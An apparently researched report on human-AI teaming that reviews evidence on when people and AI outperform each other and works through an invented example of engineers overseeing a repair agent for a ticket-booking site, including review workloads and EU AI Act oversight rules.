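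Whether the person or the AI was better alone made the largest difference. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Thomas Malone suggests that a person who is better at a task is probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI. That may be true, but the example of the 100 questions gives a simpler explanation, that people favour their own answers whoever is better. Researchers could test the two explanations by looking only at cases where the person and the AI disagree. If Malone is right, skilled people should choose the correct answer more often than they would by always keeping their own. If people only favour their own answers, they should keep them about as often when they are the weaker partner as when they are the stronger one.

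On average, it made no significant difference whether the AI explained its advice or showed how confident it was. idw's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026) reports a possible reason from a reanalysis of the same 74 papers, led by Julian Berger and Stefan Herzog of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. Participants were told the right answer after each decision in only 10 of the studies. When people got both explanations and this feedback, they and the AI together tended to outperform the better of the two. When they got explanations without feedback, the combination did clearly worse than the better of the two.

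This makes sense, since people can't learn which explanations to believe unless they find out which ones came with wrong answers. But no study in the set varied feedback within an experiment, so the studies that gave feedback may have differed in other ways. Few studies, at most ten, gave both explanations and feedback.

### What the averages leave out

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision with input from an AI, so the averages describe what Hughes and Habli call AI assistants much better than they describe teams in general. The meta-analysis also included only studies that scored each partner alone, which rules out tasks that neither can do alone. The drone crews could not have qualified, because a navigator and a photographer can't fly a drone mission without a pilot.

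Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average g was +0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to +0.87. This is far too little evidence to judge an arrangement that people who design for interdependence have recommended since the 2000s.

The averages are also dated, because the newest of these experiments is from June 2023. An AI that was right 73% of the time then may have a successor that is right 95% of the time, so the AI may now be better at a task where the person used to be. If the pattern in the meta-analysis still holds, progress in AI should make synergy rarer in tasks where a person checks a complete answer from the AI. It might make synergy more common in creative work, where language models can now do more of the routine writing. Both predictions need tests that score people alone, current AI alone, and the two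 together on the same tasks.

### Two field experiments with missing baselines

Two large experiments with language models put people to work on realistic jobs, but neither measured what the AI could do alone.

In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell’Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) studied 791 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble between May and July 2024. Each spent a day developing a new product idea for a real problem in their own business unit. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in a pair, with or without a chat tool built on GPT-4. Every pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Experts rated the proposals without knowing who had used AI.

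| Condition | Quality, compared with a person working alone without AI | Proposals in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Pair without AI | +0.24 standard deviations | +3.7 points (not significant) |
| One person with AI | +0.37 | +1.9 points (not significant) |
| Pair with AI | +0.39 | +9.2 points |

One person with AI did about as well as a pair without it. People working alone without AI mostly proposed ideas from their own side of the business, technical or commercial, but this difference disappeared when they used AI. Those who worked alone with AI also reported more enthusiasm and less frustration than those without it. A text tool can apparently provide some of the benefits of working with a colleague, including some of the enjoyment.

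This is strong evidence of augmentation, but it can't show synergy, because GPT-4 never wrote a proposal by itself. That comparison matters because many participants kept more than three-quarters of the AI's sentences in their final text. Individuals and pairs also reached almost the same average quality with AI, as they would if the scores mostly reflected what GPT-4 could do alone. The researchers could easily have tested this by giving GPT-4 the same briefs and having the same evaluators rate its proposals.

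The best hint that the people still mattered is that about 15% of proposals from pairs with AI were in the top tenth, compared with about 6% from people working alone without AI. But pairs with AI were not significantly ahead of single people with AI on this measure (p = 0.06), so the second person's contribution is uncertain. Four of the authors are employees of Procter & Gamble, which also gave money to the research institute involved. The authors say they kept full intellectual independence.

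Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, gave people a more active partner. In October 2024, 2,234 people recruited online had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report, each working with either another person or an agent built on GPT-4o. The agent could chat, edit text, and choose or generate images. Every ten seconds the software prompted it to decide whether to act. Only submitting an advertisement was left to the person. Nobody learned what their partner was until afterwards, but about 95% of those with an agent had guessed. (Ju and Aral's work on matching an agent's personality to its partner's used the same kind of task.)

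People working with an agent each submitted 50% more advertisements than people working with another person. A team of one person and an agent still submitted about a quarter fewer than a team of two people, so the agent partly replaced the second person. Independent raters scored the agent teams' text 0.33 points higher on a seven-point scale and their images 0.13 points lower. The agent teams' texts were also more alike.

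The researchers then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where people saw them 4.9 million times. Advertisements from the two kinds of team performed similarly. But the published analysis compares advertisements with the same quality ratings, so it can't show how a difference in quality would affect overall performance.

This experiment tests whether an agent is a better partner than a person. It doesn't test for augmentation or synergy, because it has no condition in which a person or an agent works alone. It does provide some evidence on how people should treat an agent. People who sent a larger share of friendly, personal messages submitted more advertisements when their partner was human, but when it was an agent they submitted fewer, and raters scored the results lower. Messages about the task showed the reverse pattern. These are correlations, and less capable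 people may have chatted more, but they don't support the idea that an agent works best when people treat it like a human colleague.

### Sharing out mammograms

A Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening got good results by combining radiologists with software that had no persona and did not converse with them. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in the Swedish programme. In the trial's AI group, the software scored each mammogram for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms with lower scores, and two read those with the highest scores. The radiologists decided whom to call back.

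*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026) reports the full results for about 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had shown a 44% cut in reading workload, from 200 readings per 100 women to about 112, so only about 12 women in 100 had a second reader.

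The software saved the second reader's time on the mammograms least likely to need a second reading. The trial can't show how much of the extra detection came from this routing and how much from the marks on the images, because every woman in the AI group had both. Some of the additional cancers might also have caused no trouble before the next screening. A fall in cancers diagnosed between screenings would be better evidence that earlier detection helped. These cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

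The trial doesn't test synergy either, since no women had their mammograms read by software alone. But its baseline was a pair of people, which makes the result more impressive than ordinary augmentation. The design also avoids part of the problem with the 100 questions, because it uses the software's score to decide which mammograms should get a second reader instead of asking a radiologist to weigh a second opinion on every case. The risk is that the only reader of a low-scoring mammogram will expect to find nothing and look less carefully. The total detection rate suggests that any such effect did not cancel out the benefit.

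### A model of when advice helps

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation of why advice sometimes makes people's judgments worse. A radiologist and an AI may both suspect a fracture because of the same shadow on an X-ray. Their agreement then rests on one piece of evidence, but the radiologist may count it as two. The researchers call this mistake *correlation neglect*.

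In the model, a question has two possible answers, and the person and the AI each have some clues. Each adds up the clues to get a score, which is positive if they favour one answer and negative if they favour the other. (The score is a log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how much more likely the clues would be under one answer than the other.) A person who neglects the overlap combines the two like this and chooses the answer that the sign of the total favours:

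total = own score + *β* × AI's score

Here *β* is how much the person trusts the AI, where 1 means full weight. The overlap, *λ*, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. If people allowed for the overlap and gave the AI its proper weight, they would always do at least as well with it as the better of the two does alone. Any loss in the model therefore comes from how people use the advice.

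The paper's formulas give the results below for a person who is right 76% of the time when working alone, trusts the AI fully and ignores the overlap.

| AI | Overlap | AI alone | Person with AI | Most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, and mostly repeats what the person knows | 0.9 | 67.3% | 75.2% | Person alone |
| As good as the person, with half its clues new | 0.5 | 76.0% | 79.3% | Together |
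| Better than the person, with half its clues new | 0.5 | 82.9% | 82.2% | AI alone |

Kong and colleagues turn these three outcomes into a rule under which designers withhold the AI's advice from people when the AI is too weak, show it in the middle range, and let the AI decide once it is strong enough. The middle range narrows as the overlap grows. Designers can therefore help a team by training an AI on cases that people find hard, even if this doesn't raise the AI's own accuracy.

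In the model, trusting the AI less can raise or lower accuracy, so a warning to distrust it could help some teams and harm others. Halving the weight the person gives the AI raises accuracy from 75.2% to 75.9% in the top row, because the person double-counts less. In the bottom row, it lowers accuracy from 82.2% to 81.0%, because the person ignores more good evidence.

In the formulas for complete neglect, the team always does at least as well as one of the two partners would alone. A more capable AI lowers the team's performance only while the AI is still fairly weak, and after that it helps. WebWire's press release about the work, *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, goes too far when it says that with high overlap and strong neglect, a team will do worse than either partner would alone, and that a more capable AI makes matters worse.

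### What the model found in real answers

Kong and colleagues applied the model to ChatBench, an earlier experiment using multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Participants answered alone, then saw an answer from one of two language models and could change their own. The analysis used 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 people.

People's accuracy rose from 61% alone to 82% with AI. But GPT-4o alone was right 88.4% of the time, compared with 85.1% for people who used it, so people did better with the model than alone but not better than the model alone (augmentation without synergy). A smaller model, Llama-3.1-8b, scored 78.7% alone and 79.5% with a person, a difference too small to tell which did better. This extends the finding from the older experiments to language models, at least for GPT-4o, though both models date from 2024.

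People lost accuracy mostly by giving the AI only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. When they disagreed with GPT-4o, they followed it 70% of the time. A simulated rule that followed it 92% of the time would have raised accuracy to 87.7%, still slightly below GPT-4o alone. Double-counting was a smaller problem, since the estimated overlap was low (0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama) and the data ruled out complete neglect.

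The same kind of rule would have lowered accuracy with Llama by 1.4 points. Kong and colleagues suggest that people did better than the rule because they could read Llama's answer and judge its reasoning, while the rule used only the person's confidence and the AI's record on each question. A general instruction to trust the AI more would evidently have removed this advantage.

### Where teams with current agents stand

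Agents can now do hours of work before a person looks at it, and AI companies have begun to publish how often their staff still need to step in. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, its agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the results were uneven, with agents succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failing at 75% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

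AI needed more human help on longer tasks. In September 2026, Kahn reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that people had intervened in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute in October 2026, although AI wrote most of the company's production code.

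These figures show that people are still heavily involved, but they don't measure how much people improve the work. The 46% is almost a measure of how well AI does alone, except that researchers chose which tasks to hand over and may have kept the hardest. Nobody reported how often people succeeded at the same tasks alone or with an agent. DeepMind's figure counts any change that a person had to steer, so it could include both a short correction and a day of debugging.

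The unevenness suggests where synergy might come from. Suppose a group has 50 monitoring tasks and 50 coding tasks, and its researchers would succeed at 70% of either kind (an invented rate). The agents alone would complete about 52 of the 100 tasks, and the researchers alone 70. If the agents did the monitoring and the researchers did the coding, they would complete about 74. The example shows that a team can achieve synergy without judging an agent's advice case by case, as long as it knows whether people or agents do better at each kind of work and checks again whenever a new model arrives.

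### What a person adds once the agent is better alone

An agent that is more accurate on average can still make more serious mistakes. Imagine an agent that handles 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. Most of the errors do 1 unit of harm each, but one is dangerous and does 500. A reviewer catches the dangerous error, misses the others and wrongly overturns 20 correct answers.

| | Errors | Accuracy | Total cost |
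|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 50 | 95.0% | 549 |
| Agent with reviewer | 69 | 93.1% | 69 |

The reviewer lowers accuracy but is well worth having when errors are weighted by how serious they are, which is why Vaccaro and colleagues recommend measures that include this weighting. The benefit depends on the reviewer catching the dangerous error, and people who watch a reliable machine often miss its rare failures. Reviewing only the cases where a mistake would be serious might keep most of the benefit and would leave fewer correct answers to overturn.

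People can also have information that the agent lacks. A doctor may have noticed that a patient was struggling to breathe, when the agent had only the scan. In the MIT model, this evidence doesn't overlap with the agent's, so even a less accurate partner can contribute something new. It may be better for the doctor to give the agent this information before it decides than to overrule it afterwards, because the agent can then weigh all the evidence together.

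Choosing between an agent's proposals is a less certain role for people. At Procter & Gamble, participants wrote five ideas and picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, while people with AI did so about 37% of the time. Guessing would have succeeded 20% of the time, so people showed some judgement, but working with AI may have weakened it. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that the AI was too approving, or that people knew less about ideas they hadn't fully worked out themselves. If so, a firm might do better to have someone who didn't work with the AI choose.

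However accurate the agent becomes, someone also has to decide what the work is for and take responsibility for the result, but neither duty requires checking every answer. A firm can find out whether its checks are worthwhile by skipping them for a random sample of low-risk cases and comparing the results later. This would give it the AI-alone baseline that both field experiments lacked, and let it see whether its reviewers were correcting the agent or overturning good answers.

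## One team designed four ways

Designing the same team under each of the four views makes their disagreements easier to see. In this invented example, three engineers keep a ticket-booking website running. A software agent built on a language model monitors the site's logs, which continuously record what its programs do. The agent diagnoses faults, proposes fixes and can apply them.

One Monday at ten o'clock, customers can't pay because the site has run out of database connections. The logs fit two explanations. Friday's software release may be failing to close its connections, or too many people may be using the site at once. The engineers know that tickets for a popular concert went on sale at ten, but the agent has no record of it.

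The agent could raise the connection limit, which takes seconds to do or undo. It could go back to the previous release, which takes ten minutes. Or it could speed up the database by deleting old bookings, which the engineers could recover only from a backup.

### Stages and levels

A designer following Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's procedure chooses a level of automation for each stage, and sets it lower where a mistake would have serious consequences. The numbers in the table are from Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale.

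| Stage | Low-risk changes | Risky changes |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Collects every log entry and highlights some | Same |
| Analysing information | Names the likeliest cause | Same |
| Selecting a decision | Chooses the fix | Suggests one fix (level 4) |
| Carrying out an action | Applies the fix, then tells the engineers (level 7) | Applies the fix if an engineer approves (level 5) |

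At ten o'clock the agent raises the limit and tells the engineers. It needs approval before it deletes any bookings. To keep the engineers in practice, the designer might also have them diagnose one fault each day before they see the agent's answer.

Nothing in this table informs the agent about the concert, so it may well identify Friday's release as the cause. A busy engineer could then approve going back to the old version without thinking about the ticket sale.

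### What the agent and the engineers need from each other

A designer using Johnson and colleagues' coactive design method is more likely to catch this, because the method has the designer list what each side can contribute and then work out the displays and controls.

| Capacity needed | Agent | Engineers | Display or control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read every log entry | Does it | Have time for only a few | Engineers can search the full logs and see which entries the agent used |
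| Know about ticket sales and planned work | Has no source | Know | A calendar that the engineers update and the agent reads |
| Find the cause | Can, not fully reliably | Can, not fully reliably | A list of possible causes with the evidence for each, which engineers can add to or cross off |
| Foresee what a fix will affect | Can, not fully reliably | Can, not fully reliably | A preview of each step, which engineers can change or skip |
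| Tell whether customers can pay again | Measures error rates | Hear from customer support | A status line that either side can reopen |

The calendar is probably the most useful item and the easiest to build. With it, the agent could put the ticket sale at the top of its list of causes at any level of automation. But the engineers would have to keep it up to date, and an outdated calendar could mislead the agent more than having none.

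### A tool with an owner

A designer following Shneiderman would build a control panel labelled "Fault diagnosis and repair", with the name of the engineer responsible for it under the label. The software monitors the logs continuously and sounds an alarm, but it starts a diagnosis only when an engineer asks for one and applies a fix only when an engineer presses a button. The engineers can also do every step by hand, including undoing a fix, and a log records who did what.

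An engineer who has just heard about the concert is therefore involved before anything changes. But if the site breaks at three in the morning, it stays broken until someone wakes up and presses the button. Shneiderman's "active appliances" could avoid this delay. Peters could set a rule in advance, such as restarting any server that has not responded for a minute, and would then be responsible for the rule as well as the software.

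### A colleague called Robin

Under the fourth view, the agent is called Robin and has a friendly manner and a place on the team's rota. At five past ten, Robin writes in the team chat that the new release might be the problem, says it is unsure and asks whether anyone knows of another reason. An engineer mentions the concert. If Robin has already gone back to the old release by mistake, it apologizes and explains what misled it. In Kox and Kerstholt's experiment, this combination restored the most trust.

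Robin's question serves the same purpose as the calendar, without anyone having to keep a calendar up to date. A program with no name could ask the same question. Either way, it works only if the program asks and an engineer reads the chat in time.

The persona doesn't determine what Robin may do. The team might treat Robin like a new recruit, with someone checking every change at first and fewer changes later. Or it might give Robin the permissions in the stage-and-level table.

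### Where the specifications differ

| | Stages and levels | Interdependence | Tool | Colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts work | The agent | Whoever notices the fault | An engineer, after an alarm | The agent |
| Who signs off | An engineer, for risky changes | An engineer, where the agent's judgement is unreliable | An engineer, for every change | An engineer, until the team trusts Robin |
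| How the agent reports doubt | A confidence figure | Competing causes, with evidence | A confidence figure and its past accuracy | "I'm not sure", in the chat |
| How it hands work back | An alarm and a switch to manual | The steps done so far, so an engineer can continue from any of them | It stops, and the log shows the current state | A request for help, with a summary |
| What people call it | Repair automation | Repair agent | Fault diagnosis and repair | Robin |

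In all four designs, the engineers can stop the agent and find out what it changed, and they would want to approve a deletion. The same program could run behind all four interfaces. Many of the entries would also work together. For example, Peters could own the repair agent, and it could show competing causes and still ask questions in the chat.

Who starts work and who signs off matter most on an ordinary day, because they determine how long customers wait and how many decisions reach the engineers. The name is the easiest thing to change, and no other row depends on it, but it may not be harmless. Managers at firms with AI agents on their organisation charts caught fewer errors in documents labelled as an AI employee's work.

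The engineers can check the agent's doubt against results if the agent reports it as a number. If it marks 50 diagnoses as 70% likely and about 35 turn out to be right, the engineers can take its figures seriously, but if only 20 are right, they know to discount them. "I'm not sure" is quicker to read, but the engineers can't score it.

### Sixty changes a day

Whatever the interface, the reviewing has to fit into the working day. Suppose the agent proposes 60 changes a day and each takes ten minutes to review. Reviewing them all takes ten hours. If the three engineers can each spare two hours, they have six hours, enough for 36 changes. They have to batch the other 24, drop them, or let the agent apply them without prior review.

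The strict tool design doesn't allow the last of these, because an engineer has to press the button every time. The engineers could still review all 60 changes by spending six minutes on each instead of ten. The log would then show that a person had approved every change, although each review was 40% shorter than it should have been.

Level six on the ten-level scale would fail in a different way. At that level, the agent goes ahead unless someone objects within a set time. Once the engineers fall behind, any change they don't reach in time goes through unreviewed, which could include the deletion of old bookings.

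It would be better to choose by how easily the engineers could reverse a mistake. Suppose one restart in 20 is wrong, and a wrong restart costs an engineer 15 minutes. The expected cost is 0.75 minutes per restart, far less than the ten minutes a review takes. Now suppose only one deletion in 50 is wrong, but recovering the data takes three eight-hour days, or 1,440 minutes. The expected cost is 28.8 minutes per deletion, so review saves time as long as the reviewer catches more than about a third of the wrong ones. The agent is more reliable at deletions than at restarts in this example, and the deletions are still the changes to review. (The sums leave out what customers lose, which could justify reviewing some restarts too.)

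A day's work might then look like this:

| Kind of change | Number | What happens | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to undo, such as deleting data | 14 | An engineer reviews each one first | 140 minutes |
| Affects customers directly, such as refunds or emails | 10 | An engineer reviews each one first | 100 minutes |
| The same change on several servers | 12, in two batches | An engineer reviews each batch first, and the agent tries it on one server | 30 minutes |
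| Quick to undo, such as restarts and most settings | 24 | The agent applies them, and an engineer checks six afterwards | 60 minutes |

That adds up to 330 minutes and leaves half an hour to spare. If one engineer is away, the team has only 240 minutes, but the reviews that have to come first take 270. At least three changes then have to wait until the next day, so the designer has to make sure the agent holds risky changes in a queue when nobody answers.

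Being able to undo a change only helps if someone or something notices that the change was wrong. For each of the 24 unreviewed changes, the agent should save the previous setting, watch the error rate and restore the setting if errors rise. It should also make these changes one at a time, because ten changes that are harmless individually can cause a hard-to-trace fault when made together.

Someone also has to decide what counts as quick to undo. If the agent classifies its own changes, a wrong classification lets a risky change through without review. The engineers can avoid this by writing a list of permitted kinds of change in advance, much like the policies Klein and colleagues suggested in 2004.

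The list also needs checking whenever the agent changes. In their commentary *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out that extra tools and accumulated memory can alter an agent's behaviour, as new models and instructions can. They don't measure how often this happens. The calculation for restarts depends on an error rate of one in 20, so the engineers should measure that rate again after a change before they rely on it.

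### Comparing the designs with two published lists

Teams that don't want to work all this out themselves can use two recent lists of advice. *Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams* (Yurrita, Dell'Anna and colleagues, 2026), presented in May at the AAMAS conference on software agents, gives 24 guidelines for teams that include large language model (LLM) agents. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from June, gives 14 principles. Their advice on the points where the four designs differ is roughly as follows.

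| | Yurrita and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting work | Fit the agent's initiative to the way the team works | Respond by default, and keep interruptions that aren't urgent to a minimum |
| Signing off | Share initiative on tasks that depend on each other, and correct agents that stray from the team's goals | Let control shift with the risk and the phase of the task, and always let users override the agent |
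| Reporting doubt | Show data sources and uncertainty | Explain as much as the task and the user's expertise require |
| Recovering from mistakes | Learn from past interactions and feedback | Share the work of repair between agent and user |
| Name and persona | Evaluate the effect of personality and embodiment | Fit human-likeness to the task, and test whether it helps |

Either list would suit the stage-and-level design or the interdependence design with few changes. The strict tool fits less well, because both lists are written for agents that take some initiative. Both lists support Robin on the condition that designers find out what a persona does before relying on it.

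Zhu and colleagues recommend social cues such as warmth and the word "we", but warn that these can lead to too much trust. They cite research in which warmth made people want an agent as a teammate, even when its competence was a better guide to its performance. Warmth might help a team whose engineers ignore the agent. The engineers in this case are short of time to check the agent's work, and a warmer manner wouldn't give them more time.

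A team could follow both lists and still fall 24 reviews short every day, because neither list tells designers to check whether people have enough time to review every decision that needs it. The closest item is Zhu and colleagues' principle that designers should put the most effort into preventing the most serious errors.

### How the lists were made, and what has been tested

Yurrita and colleagues began with a workshop in which 15 experts on human-AI teams watched a video of OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator and wrote requirements for a version better suited to teamwork. The experts wanted guidelines that also covered the human members and the organisation, and that allowed for the differences between people and agents. The researchers then combined the workshop's ideas with 481 recommendations from 93 papers on people working with language models to make 27 guidelines. Each guideline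 is addressed to the agent, the person working with it, the team's designer or the organisation.

Ten more experts tested the guidelines on invented stories about an agent going wrong. The researchers discarded one expert's answers because their quality dropped partway through. The experts suggested ways to prevent each problem and rated groups of guidelines for relevance and clarity. The guidelines suited the stories about a coding assistant and a legal assistant, but suited the one about a travel assistant less well. One expert asked, "Who is the team here?" The engineering team's situation resembles the coding story, so the guidelines are probably relevant to that team. But the nine remaining experts were divided among four stories, so not many can have considered the coding one.

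The experts' comments reduced the list to 24 guidelines and changed some of the wording. For example, the guideline on checking the agent's output now calls for the agent to provide "information" instead of "explanations", because the experts thought explanations might make people rely on the agent too much. No working team has tried any of the guidelines as part of this research, so nobody knows whether following them reduces faults or improves checking.

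Zhu and colleagues searched one digital library in April 2026 and kept 106 papers published since 2019, only eight of which they classed as about teamwork. They sorted the findings into 15 themes and dropped one that concerned the design process instead of the agent's behaviour. Experiments therefore support many of the individual principles, though to varying degrees.

The principle of sharing repair work comes mainly from a single study, which compared three ways of sorting out misunderstandings with a conversational agent. People preferred to share the effort with the agent. The study is better evidence of what users like than of which method fixes the most misunderstandings.

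The advice to prefer consistent behaviour has more evidence behind it, including research on a real-time game in which people coped better with systematic errors than with random ones. The engineers could benefit from consistency because, if an agent always names the latest release as the cause, they soon learn to check what else happened that morning.

For office work, the advice on human-likeness relies largely on one study of productivity assistants. Participants disagreed about human-like assistants, and several thought a human-like appearance was unnecessary. That is limited evidence for a decision about Robin, so the recommendation to run a test is the most useful part of the principle.

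In the only test of the whole list, three evaluators rated nine commercial agents on a scale from −2 to +2. Claude Code averaged +0.43. Across all nine agents, the lowest score was −1.22, for preventing unhealthy dependency. The exercise shows that people who know the principles well can use them to find faults in a product. Nobody compared the ratings with users' results, so the ratings aren't evidence that agents with higher scores are better to work with.

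The research behind such advice is also uneven. Wang, Wu and colleagues (*Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, 2025) reviewed 133 studies of people working with agents and found that most focused on roles and coordination. Far fewer looked at how teams form or improve over a long period. The engineers can therefore be more confident in advice about who does what than in advice about introducing the agent or learning from a year's mistakes.

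### What European law requires of overseers

For some systems, human oversight will be a legal requirement. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers AI systems that the law classes as high-risk. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider has to supply such a system in a form that lets the people overseeing it do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

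- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI covered by the product laws in Annex I. One reason was that the technical standards companies need were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one had appeared by then.

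An agent that repairs a booking site is unlikely to be high-risk, because under the amended law, software meant only to improve performance, efficiency or convenience doesn't count as a safety component. If the same engineers ran an electricity grid and the agent was meant to prevent accidents, it could be high-risk.

All four designs could meet most of Article 14, because it concerns what overseers can understand and do, and doesn't mention names or personas. The interdependence design comes closest without changes, since its displays already show the evidence and let an engineer change or skip a step. The requirement about over-reliance is the hardest to build into an interface, because a warning on the screen might make the engineers aware of the problem without making them more careful.

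The article doesn't require a person to approve every action, so it may allow the agent to apply the 24 easily reversible changes without approval. It is stricter about remote biometric identification, where two competent people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. If the engineers had to review each change twice, at ten minutes per review, their six hours a day would cover only 18 changes.
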